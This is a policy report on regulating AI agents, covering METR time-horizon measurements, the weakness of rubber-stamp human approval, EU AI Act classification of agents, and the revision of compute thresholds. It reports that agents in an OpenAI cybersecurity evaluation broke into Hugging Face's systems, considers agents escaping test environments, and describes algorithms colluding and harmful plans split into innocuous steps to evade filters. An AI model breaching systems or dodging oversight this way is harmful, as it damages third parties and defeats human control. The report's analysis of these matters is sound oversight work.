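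The early figures also need careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 falls in the easy range, so the later growth is better evidence of greater ability.

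The tasks also favour work that software can check. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities relevant to AI research as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

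In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that even in software, the horizons overstate what models can do in ordinary work. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, which show much shorter horizons on real tasks. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's figures predicted. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so the gap may differ between companies.

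These criticisms cast more doubt on the size of the change than on its direction. A model that fails at a day's work half the time still needs supervision, and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* doubts that a record horizon will by itself persuade companies to hand over control. But the main limit on using a model as an agent is now often what people allow it to do, whereas in 2023 it was what the model was able to do. Horizons also rose over many models, with no obvious point at which tools became agents.

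### When approval becomes a formality

If a law treats software as a tool as long as a person approves its actions, companies have an incentive to keep the approval step and make it as quick as possible. Suppose server software proposes 1,000 commands a day. An administrator who spends 30 seconds on each needs more than eight hours, while one who spends five seconds finishes in less than an hour and a half. Both leave a record of 1,000 approvals, but only the first has had much chance to understand the commands.

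Most of the commands will be harmless, which makes careful checking seem pointless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the administrator may approve harmless ones all day before seeing a dangerous one. The dangerous command may also look harmless by itself, because its effect depends on 20 earlier ones. As the software takes over more of the work, the administrator gets less practice and becomes worse at spotting mistakes.

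Gwern gives evidence of this from several fields. The US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he cites press reports suggesting that operational pressure was leading some of them to rubber-stamp decisions. High-speed trading firms cannot have many people check decisions. When Knight Capital's trading software went wrong, people had difficulty finding the fault before the losses mounted.

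Skill and attention may not be enough to make human approval useful. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players added value mainly by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. These players wanted to win and examined one move at a time, but their approval eventually made the results worse.

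The evidence closest to language-model agents comes from the people OpenAI asked to rate its models' answers for training. Gwern reports that raters were easily fooled by fluent but wrong text, particularly when it went beyond their knowledge or needed research to check. An administrator who reads a confident explanation of an unfamiliar command is in much the same position.

These cases show how approval can fail when decisions are too numerous, too fast or too difficult for the person making them, but none measures how carefully people approve a modern AI agent's commands, and the evidence on drones is second-hand. Drexler's distinction suggests a partial remedy, which is to ask people only about the few decisions that matter most and give them time to think. But someone must decide in advance which decisions those are, and a long series of minor commands could still do serious damage.

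A regulator who relied on human approval would therefore need to check that the approval process worked. The time reviewers spend on each decision would be a useful first sign. A better test would be to slip harmless imitations of dangerous commands into the queue and count how many the reviewers stop, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons.

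## How do current laws treat AI agents?

Under the EU AI Act, the strictest rules for software depend mainly on what the provider intends it to be used for. Having a person approve every action therefore makes little difference to whether those rules apply. A program that only gives advice about job applicants can face stricter rules than an agent that works on a company's servers all night.

The EU AI Act does not define agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) considers this a deliberate choice by lawmakers, who did not want to rewrite the definitions each time developers found a new way to build AI. The draft technical standards that will spell out the Act's requirements do not use "agent" as a legal category either.

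### One agent, two sets of rules

The European Commission's help desk says that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so it usually falls under the rules for both. The model is the trained network. It becomes a system when somebody adds other components, such as the user interface that an agent usually has.

These rules can apply to several companies at once. Suppose one company trains a language model, another builds a recruitment agent around it, and an employer uses the agent. The model's developer has the duties for general-purpose models. The company that built the agent is the system's provider, and the employer is its "deployer", the Act's term for whoever uses a system under their own authority.

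Autonomy's role is clearest in the rules for models. The help desk says autonomy and tool use, both Annex XIII criteria, can be decisive when the Commission designates a model for the stricter tier. Providers in that tier can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the code requires them to assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

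The code also calls for testing the model with tools and a scaffold. A provider might give the model a long task, such as handling customer requests, and watch whether it starts taking unintended actions as conditions change. Compute thresholds don't account for scaffolds, and these tests partly make up for that, but only for models already in the systemic-risk tier.

The rules for AI systems apply to an agent regardless of which model it uses. No system may manipulate people in harmful ways or exploit their vulnerabilities, and an agent that interacts with people must generally make clear that it is an AI. The much heavier duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply only if the system is high-risk.

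### When a system is high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. That list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the specific uses named within each area count.

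Nannini and colleagues observe that the vast majority of agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls external tools. An agent's legal treatment therefore depends on the area in which it works, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. The table gives four of the paper's examples.

| Agent | What it does | Main EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens and ranks CVs, schedules interviews, drafts rejections | High-risk under the AI Act; data-protection limits on automated decisions |
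| Customer service | Answers questions, looks up orders, pays refunds | AI Act transparency rules; data protection; high-risk if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
| Programming | Writes, tests and deploys code | AI Act transparency rules; the Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into products with digital elements |
| Accounting | Reads invoices, routes them for approval, triggers payments | Data protection; high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness |

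The accounting agent would be high-risk under Annex III if it judged whether people are creditworthy, but not merely because it can pay out a company's money. The unattended server software described earlier would probably fall outside Annex III unless it had a safety role in critical infrastructure. A program that ranks CVs is on the list even if it never sends an email. Annex III mostly covers decisions that affect people's rights and opportunities, so as a trigger for regulation it misses some of the damage that agents can do by acting.

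The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how companies should apply these tests but are not binding. The Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products.

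The European Commission considers that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system under Annex III, because it does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk. An employer who pays someone to click "approve" on each of a recruitment agent's decisions is therefore still using a high-risk system.

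Human involvement can matter indirectly, through four exemptions. A provider may exempt a system that has a listed use if the system only:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
- prepares for an assessment.

The work left to people can help show that one of these exemptions applies. But the Commission reads them narrowly, and a system that profiles people cannot qualify for them. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will do a job.

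The Commission also considers how much people rely on the system in practice. In its example, software assigns risk scores to job applicants before a caseworker reads their files. The software is high-risk because the scores heavily influence who advances, even though a person formally reviews the applications.

### An office assistant ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a general office assistant that can read email, edit documents and work through long tasks unattended. An employer with 200 applications for one job asks it for the five best candidates. The use itself is clearly on the list of high-risk uses. The Commission's examples include a tool that gives recruiters a "top 5", and that tool is high-risk even though the recruiters may overrule it.

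It is harder to say whether the assistant was a high-risk system when the employer bought it. That depends on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider must make this assessment before it puts the system on the market, and the assessment does not change if someone later uses the assistant for recruitment. The table applies the draft guidelines to four versions of the case.

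| How the provider presents the assistant | What the employer does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Advertises recruitment as one of its uses | Asks it to rank applicants | High-risk from the start, and the provider has the duties |
| Advertises it for any office task, with one line in the terms of service that forbids recruitment | Asks it to rank applicants | Probably high-risk from the start, because one line is not enough |
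| Excludes recruitment clearly in all its materials | Sets it up to rank applicants | Not high-risk as sold, but the employer probably takes on a provider's duties |
| Excludes recruitment clearly in all its materials | Tells it to "deal with the inbox", and it ranks the applications as one of its steps | Unclear |

Gardhouse and colleagues note that before the European Commission's draft appeared, lawyers did not know whether a provider could avoid the high-risk category by describing its agent's purpose narrowly. The Commission now proposes to treat a system presented as useful for almost anything as having high-risk purposes too, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider could avoid this only by limiting the system's uses consistently in everything it publishes about the product. For example, banning CV sorting in the terms of service would not be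 enough if the advertisements showed the assistant doing it.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this may set a high bar. Many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly promote their products for human resources, legal research and public-sector decisions, which all touch on areas in Annex III. These providers would have to change how they sell their products or accept the high-risk duties.

If the provider consistently excludes recruitment, the employer can become the provider under Article 25, the rule on changes of purpose. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that this can happen to a company that uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose, or builds an agent to sift CVs. The company must then manage the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system conforms to the Act and register it in an EU database. An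 employer that buys a product made for recruitment has much lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it and telling applicants about it.

An employer that becomes a provider in this way may know very little about the model inside the assistant. The EU tried to help in its 2026 amendments to the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the original provider must now supply technical documentation, describe the system's known limitations and give the new provider technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. It seems fair not to make a company support a use it has forbidden, but the exclusions that keep a general assistant out of the high-risk category may also free its provider from helping the employer, which would then have to document and test a system somebody else built.

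Schnurr's concern about this rule applies most strongly to the last case in the table, where nobody chose the high-risk use. The provider excluded recruitment and could argue that using the agent for it was misuse, which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. The draft does not say whether an agent's own choice of steps can change its purpose, or whether the employer changed the purpose just by giving a broad instruction. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a company takes on a provider's duties, and they may answer these questions.

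Intended purpose is a reasonable test for most products because their uses follow from their design. A credit-scoring program is of little use for marking exams, but a general agent can do both, and its provider and buyer may not know in advance which tasks it will perform. The Commission's broad rule makes it harder for providers to evade the Act through careful wording, but it may also cover assistants that nobody will ever use for hiring or credit. Providers will probably respond by excluding every use listed in Annex III, which would leave more of the compliance work to their customers.

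### When one agent does several tasks

Many recruitment tasks are exempt or fall outside the list if they are all a system does. The Commission's examples show that a system's classification depends closely on its task.

| Task | Status on its own |
|---|---|
| Organise the information in CVs into a searchable database | Exempt |
| Check an applicant's professional registration against an official register | Exempt |
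| Schedule interviews | Exempt |
| Score applicants' answers and rank the applicants | High-risk |
| Search professional sites and produce a shortlist of candidates | High-risk |
| Help an applicant adapt their own CV to a vacancy | Outside the listed use |

A developer might try to use these distinctions by splitting a recruitment agent into small parts. One would extract facts from CVs, another would compare them with the job description, and a third would schedule interviews for the applicants who match best. The Commission would treat the parts as one system if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and the interview scheduler would then lose its exemption. It says the same applies to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

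This rule seems necessary, since almost any agent's work consists of small steps that look harmless separately. But the draft is inconsistent about when the rule applies. One paragraph applies it only when the linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph appears to deny the exemptions to any component of an agentic system, and cites a paragraph on a different subject as support. Read literally, that would deny an exemption to an interview scheduler just because it was part of an agent. The narrower version fits better with the rest of the draft, which still allows exemptions for procedural functions that are genuinely separable.

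### Do the high-risk duties suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues focus on high-risk agents that run on a systemic-risk model, because the Act's strictest duties for both systems and models apply to them. Even for these agents, they find that many of the duties are a poor fit. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company has a distinct role. An agent that chooses its own tools and adapts to each task can violate all three assumptions.

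A provider must declare how accurate a high-risk system is. That is straightforward for software that recognises objects in photographs, because testers know the right answers. It is much harder for an agent that allocates a limited housing assistance budget, because the agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, and reasonable people may disagree about which family should come first.

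The duty to make a system robust is more promising because it concerns how the system behaves when conditions change. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations whose pricing algorithms learned to collude, which raised margins. A regulator could interpret robustness to cover such interactions. But the Act mainly describes robustness as resistance to technical faults, with remedies such as backup systems, and a pricing agent can collude without any fault.

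Another gap concerns human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, either through built-in features or through measures for the deployer to take. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to take those measures. Deployers must assign competent people, follow the instructions and monitor the system, but the authors doubt that these duties extend to complex oversight arrangements. The deployer often decides an agent's permissions, so it may have the most control over the agent even though it has the lightest duties.

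Some familiar safeguards also work less well on agents. An automatic shutdown needs a trigger specified in advance, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do harm without setting it off. Restoring a computer to an earlier state cannot recall an email or reverse a payment that the recipient has already spent. A model's filters can block a single request for help with a weapon, but they are less likely to detect a harmful plan spread over many ordinary actions.

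These criticisms concern the duties more than the trigger, and technical standards could address some of them. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on risk management requires providers to take a system's autonomy into account. A more autonomous recruitment agent would need more thorough risk management, even though its autonomy played no part in making it high-risk. However, most of the standards were still in preparation in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that regulators have enough technical staff to check such agents, and expect that splitting enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office will delay action.

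### Agents that change after approval

Nannini and colleagues make the stronger claim that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Behavioural drift means that a system starts to act differently while people are using it. A provider must show that a high-risk system conforms to the Act before release, and may have to assess it again after a substantial modification. The provider can plan for some changes, so it needs to know whether a later change was planned or is a substantial modification.

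Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on which of its suggestions recruiters accept. After six months, the notes lead it to put graduates of two universities at the top of every list, although nobody has changed the model's weights or installed an update. If the provider has kept dated copies of the notes, it can rerun old applications with each copy to find when the rankings changed. Without those copies, the provider cannot show that the agent now in use still behaves like the one it assessed.

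The claim covers only drift that nobody can trace, so better records could make many agents compliant. Those records may be hard to keep, because an agent may depend on a model that another company updates and on websites and databases that change without notice. The claim is also a legal interpretation, not a ruling. The duties for Annex III uses do not apply until December 2027, so providers of such agents are not yet breaching them.

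Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This inventory would help with classification as well as drift, because a provider that lists "rank applicants" as a possible action has identified a high-risk use. Regulators could also attach duties directly to such actions and permissions, without first asking what the provider intended.

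### Agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an August report by METR. The harm came from a test rather than a product in a customer's hands, so regulators need to know which duties apply to an agent before anyone sells it.

The high-risk rules would have little effect at that stage. A provider must comply with them when it puts a system on the market or into service, and a developer has done neither with an agent it is only testing. Even after release, the rules would apply only if the provider intended the agent for a listed use, and a provider is unlikely to describe its product as intended for breaking into other companies.

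The duties for systemic-risk models start earlier. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use, and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Under the code of practice, providers should use the results of the risk assessment when deciding whether to develop a model at all. A provider that follows the code should therefore consider what an agent could reach if it got out of its test environment. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that attackers could also steal models or code by hijacking agents that AI companies' staff use.

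It is less certain how far these duties apply to a model that never goes on sale in Europe. The Act defines a provider partly as one that places a model on the market. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before release, apart from testing in real-world conditions. The exception for real-world testing fits a planned trial with real users, but it is doubtful that it would cover a model that escapes from a laboratory test. The case for applying the duties is stronger when the developer plans to release the model, since it may have to notify the Commission during training.

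A company that tests a new scaffold around someone else's model has even fewer duties. The model's provider must consider how others might use the model. But the company that gives the agent its tools and internet access probably has no specific duties under the Act until it releases the agent or puts it to use.

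## How have governments revised their compute thresholds?

A developer's duties while it is still testing an agent depend largely on whether the underlying model is a systemic-risk model, which in most cases depends on the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The lawmakers who agreed on that number in 2023 expected it to need changing. Yet neither the EU nor any American state has changed the number in a compute threshold after it took effect. In the United States, politicians have withdrawn whole instruments and written new ones that kept the old number. The European Commission can change the EU's number without a new law, but it has spent more than a year considering whether to.

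### How compute entered the AI Act

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no compute threshold. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the proposal divided AI into unacceptable, high and limited risk. A system's category depended mainly on its use. This did not suit large language models, because one customer may use a model to rank job applicants and another may use it to write birthday cards.

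The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models. Their final agreement, reached in December 2023, included the 10^25 threshold. GPT-4 was then just above the threshold, and Erben and colleagues think the negotiators probably chose that number to cover models that matched the most advanced ones of the time.

### A duty to revise with no deadline

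Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the article's thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, as technology develops, but only "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It sets no date for a first review and no interval between reviews, so the Commission largely decides when a change is necessary.

The paragraph also leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall. It gives two examples of technological developments: algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and increased hardware efficiency, which is a reason to raise it because it makes large training runs cheaper. The phrase "state of the art" suggests that the threshold should follow the most advanced models, but the Commission could cite the paragraph to support a change in either direction.

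Article 97 sets out the procedure for a delegated act. The Commission must first consult experts chosen by the member states. After it adopts the act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three months. If either objects, the act does not enter into force, but neither can amend the threshold the Commission chose.

A government could in theory take the Commission to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to change the threshold. Because the Commission is required to change it only "when necessary", the government would have to show that a change was already necessary, which would be hard while experts still disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall.

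### What the outside experts advised

The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to advise on the rules for general-purpose models. One result was a study by Erben and colleagues, which represents their views rather than the Commission's. It recommends a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and explains how to keep the number up to date.

Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator review the threshold twice a year, with advice from technical experts. At each review, the regulator would examine how many models exceed the threshold, how much more capable recent models have become, and how far algorithms have improved. If tests keep finding little risk in models above the threshold, it should take that as a sign that the threshold is too low.

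Reviews need to be frequent because training runs grow quickly. By one estimate, a regulator who reviews the threshold every six months should allow for training compute to double between reviews, which is equivalent to fourfold growth a year. If the largest runs instead grow fivefold a year, they grow by a factor of about 2.24 every six months. After four reviews that each doubled the threshold, it would be 16 times its original level, while the largest runs would have grown 25-fold.

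Developers also need advance notice of changes, since a training run typically takes two to six months. A company might begin a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP when the threshold is 10^26 and find that the regulator has lowered it to 5 × 10^25 before the run ends. Erben and colleagues therefore want the regulator to publish a range of likely future thresholds, based on recent growth in compute. Companies could plan around this forecast, though it would not bind the regulator. Only exceptional circumstances would justify a sudden change.

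The study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, but its more detailed discussion leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. The two are compatible, because such a body could follow developments all year and call an extra review after a technical breakthrough. Erben and colleagues think a permanent staff would learn more than a committee that meets occasionally. They also ask whether regulators could fund their own experiments on algorithmic efficiency, because evidence about the largest models is expensive to gather.

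Erben and colleagues identify one development that no revision could fix. Developers might stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones through post-training that uses little compute. Capabilities would then rise while total compute stayed almost the same. A regulator could lower the threshold drastically to catch the improved models, but would also catch many ordinary ones. In 2025, Erben and colleagues saw no sign that developers were making this shift.

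The proposed schedule of reviews every six months does not fit the EU's procedure well. If the Parliament or the Council extended the objection period, a change could take six months to enter into force after the Commission adopted it, so the next review would start before the change had taken effect. The Commission could reduce the delay by setting several future increases in one delegated act, but the Parliament and the Council might hesitate to approve thresholds based on forecasts.

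### The campaign to raise the European number

In June 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the German digital industry association Bitkom called for regular revisions of the methods and thresholds (*AI Act Simplification*, 2025). In the longer term, it wanted the EU to assess systemic risk by capabilities.

By then, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to an article for the regulatory news service MLex, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large language models, is French. The Commission planned to brief national governments in September 2025 at a meeting of the AI Board, where they coordinate how they apply the Act.

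Some people wanted a revision for other reasons. Bertuzzi reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about AI's dangers, supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the classification. Providers can already contest it, as the law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, so the experts presumably wanted a broader or easier way to do so.

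Companies and safety researchers both support raising the threshold, but for different reasons, so their shared support may not make the change easy. A company just above 10^25 would no longer have duties it finds expensive. A safety researcher may accept a higher threshold so that a small regulator can concentrate on the most capable models, but only if the regulator can still regulate dangerous models below it.

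In October 2025 Germany asked the Commission for a more fundamental change, in more than ten pages of requests for the Digital Omnibus, a planned package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to the German technology news site Heise's report *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, the government wanted the criteria for high-impact capabilities revised so that they don't rely on computing power alone. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would take a short delegated act, but replacing compute with other criteria would require the EU to agree on what to measure and how.

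Bertuzzi reports that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from the Omnibus, its wider simplification of digital law. It had a practical reason, since it could already change the number by delegated act, and putting the change in the Omnibus would have let the Parliament and the Council negotiate over the number and perhaps the rest of the chapter.

In February 2026 the Commission seemed to be giving the compute threshold more priority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note, seen by MLex, that ranked the measures still needed under the AI Act. The Commission had made the threshold one of its priorities for the year and moved the criteria for systemic risk down its list. It was therefore more willing to reconsider the number than to make the broader change Germany had requested. LexisNexis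 adds that the Commission can choose when to adopt such measures if the law sets no date, as with Article 51(3).

Although an update to the threshold was on a priority list, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had still not committed to one by April. Experts and national governments had urged an update. Tens of models were about to pass the threshold, and the Commission would gain the power to fine their providers in August. Bertuzzi describes the question as an early test of whether the EU can adapt its rules without making them unpredictable.

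### The Omnibus left the number unchanged

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act left Article 51 and its compute threshold of 10^25 unchanged. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, made the amendments. The European Commission's online edition of the Act, consolidated to 27 July, labels the passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and Article 51 has no such label.

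The negotiations help explain why. They were urgent mostly because the high-risk rules would have applied from August 2026, although the technical standards for them were not ready. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working document from March, contains comments from 21 governments. Denmark wanted postponing deadlines to remain the main aim. Finland opposed any addition that would complicate the negotiations and push the law closer to August. Germany referred the others to a position paper it had submitted on 23 October 2025, but a debate over how to define the most capable models would have been the kind of addition Finland opposed.

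There is little sign of a change since then. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Board met on 18 November 2026 and discussed technological developments, regulatory sandboxes (schemes for testing AI under supervision) and prohibited practices, among other things. It mentions no new compute threshold, although a short summary could omit a discussion that produced no decision.

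The delay is a problem even for those who want the threshold raised. Erben and colleagues' expert pool finished its work in June 2025. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they had grown about tenfold by November 2026. A threshold of 10^26 would now be roughly as far below the largest runs as 10^25 was when Erben and colleagues recommended replacing it, and the Commission would need to set the threshold at about 10^27 to achieve what they proposed. Nobody outside the companies can confirm that growth has continued at this rate.

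Today the provider of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP must prove that the model deserves an exception. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, it could still designate such a model individually, but its staff would have to find the model and make the case for designation.

### Two short-lived federal thresholds

American federal rules gave officials more freedom to revise a threshold, but neither of the two main rules lasted long enough to show whether officials would use it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report, and to update the definitions regularly as needed. The numbers in the order applied until the secretary issued the first definitions.

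In September 2024, less than a year after President Biden signed the executive order, the Commerce Department proposed reporting rules that kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations for models but changed the test for computing clusters. The order covered clusters that had a very high total computing speed and chips connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. The department proposed raising the connection speed to 300 gigabits per second. The order had anticipated technical revisions of this kind, but the department had not finished the rules when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

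A few days before that, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned exports of advanced chips. The rule also required companies to obtain a licence before they exported the weights of closed-weight models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download.

The rule also exempted closed-weight models less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model. There would be little point in stopping a foreign company from obtaining one model if it could freely download a better one. As open-weight models improved, more closed-weight models would become exempt without officials having to amend the rule.

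If power is judged by training compute, this exemption would have changed nothing at first. Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open-weight model by that measure, was trained with about 4 × 10^25 operations, so any closed-weight model that used less was already below the 10^26 threshold. If a developer had later published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed-weight models between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 would have become exempt.

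An exemption of this kind depends on what is publicly available rather than what is dangerous. That makes sense for export controls, since a licence cannot keep a capability secret once anyone can download it. It would make less sense for safety tests or incident reports, because a model that can help someone build a weapon needs just as much testing when another such model is already public. The exemption would also have let a foreign developer weaken American controls by publishing a powerful model.

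The rule never had much practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of its requirements, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. President Trump had already revoked the executive order with another order on the first day of his second term. Both cases show that when officials can easily revise a threshold, a new administration can also easily abandon it.

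### The California bill with a built-in revision process

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 1047, would have given an agency the power to change the compute threshold. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered fine-tuned versions if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figures by regulation and updated them each year. A new board of frontier AI experts and other members would have had to approve the regulations.

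The cost test would have raised the effective compute threshold automatically as computing became cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer would need more than 1.4 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million, so cost would already have been the stricter of the two tests. If computing prices halved, the developer would need about 2.9 × 10^26. But the threshold would rise only as fast as prices fell, which is slower than frontier training runs have grown.

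Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public a false sense of security about controlling the technology, when smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. The bill included a process for updating the threshold, but this did not address his objection to using size as a trigger.

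Newsom then convened a group of experts, who advised in 2025 that compute thresholds worked best when combined with other measures. A year after his veto, he signed Senate Bill 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and still does not cover small models. But it requires much less of developers than the earlier bill did, mainly to publish information and report incidents. It also replaces the earlier bill's threshold for the cost of the model with one for the company's revenue.

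### How the $500 million test works

California's $500 million revenue test separates large frontier developers from smaller ones, but it applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. Revenue unrelated to AI counts toward the $500 million.

| Company | Largest model | Revenue last year | Status in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded start-up | 3 × 10^26 operations | $80 million | Frontier developer, with the basic duties |
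| Established AI company | 3 × 10^26 operations | $8 billion | Large frontier developer, with all the duties |
| Retail group that trains its own models | 5 × 10^25 operations | $40 billion | Outside the law |
| University | 2 × 10^25 operations | $3 billion | Outside the law |

The start-up's model may be as capable as the established company's, but the start-up does not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do, but it gives some indication of whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff. California's lawmakers used it to decide which companies could reasonably take on the heavier duties.

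Revenue also lags behind model development. If the start-up earns $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in 2028, even if it released the model two years earlier. A company that spends billions of dollars of investors' money on a model before it has many customers can avoid the heavier duties while it is growing fastest.

As computing becomes cheaper, smaller companies will train models above 10^26 operations. Under a fixed compute threshold alone, they would all take on the full set of duties, but the revenue test would leave most of them with only the basic ones. The test does not extend any duties to dangerous models below the compute threshold, however much their developers earn.

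New York also switched its trigger from the cost of the model to the revenue of the company. Its legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The final version of March 2026 changed the trigger to match California's law, nine months before the act was due to take effect. It kept the compute threshold at 10^26.

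### Who reviews the state definitions?

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" in light of recent developments. It recommends to the legislature whether to update them, but cannot change them itself.

The statute requires the department to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and to take advice from academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies. The department must also consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition would apply to them, how simple the test would be, and whether outsiders could verify the result. These criteria resemble the reasons Heim and Koessler give for using compute, so the criteria may favour keeping a compute threshold over replacing it with a capability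 test.

New York's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, but an agency ordinarily cannot change a number in a statute unless the legislature has given it that power. Changing the compute threshold would therefore normally require another act.

The threshold is harder to raise than to lower because three states use the same number. Most developers of large models offer them throughout the country, so they must comply with all three laws. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, a developer with a model of 5 × 10^26 would still have to comply in New York and Illinois until their legislatures did the same. If California alone lowered its threshold to 10^25, many more developers would immediately have new duties.

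### Comparing the ways to revise a threshold

The table compares five ways to keep a compute threshold current. Its judgements are based on Erben and colleagues' objections and on what has happened in Europe and the United States so far.

| Method | Example | Speed | Predictability | Openness to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | California SB 53 | Usually slow, from several months to years | High once the law has passed | High, but much of the debate is public |
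| Delegated act | Article 51(3) of the AI Act | Three to six months after adoption, with no date for starting | Moderate, because the procedure is known but the timing is not | High, since companies and governments can press the Commission for years |
| Scheduled review | Erben and colleagues' twice-yearly reviews | Moderate, and only if the reviewer can act on the result | High | Moderate, and mostly before each review |
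| Relative threshold | One tenth of the largest known training run | Immediate | Low for the number, though the formula is fixed | Low after adoption, but leading developers can influence the number |
| Expert discretion | A permanent regulatory body | Potentially very fast | Low | Hard to see, because contact with companies is continuous |

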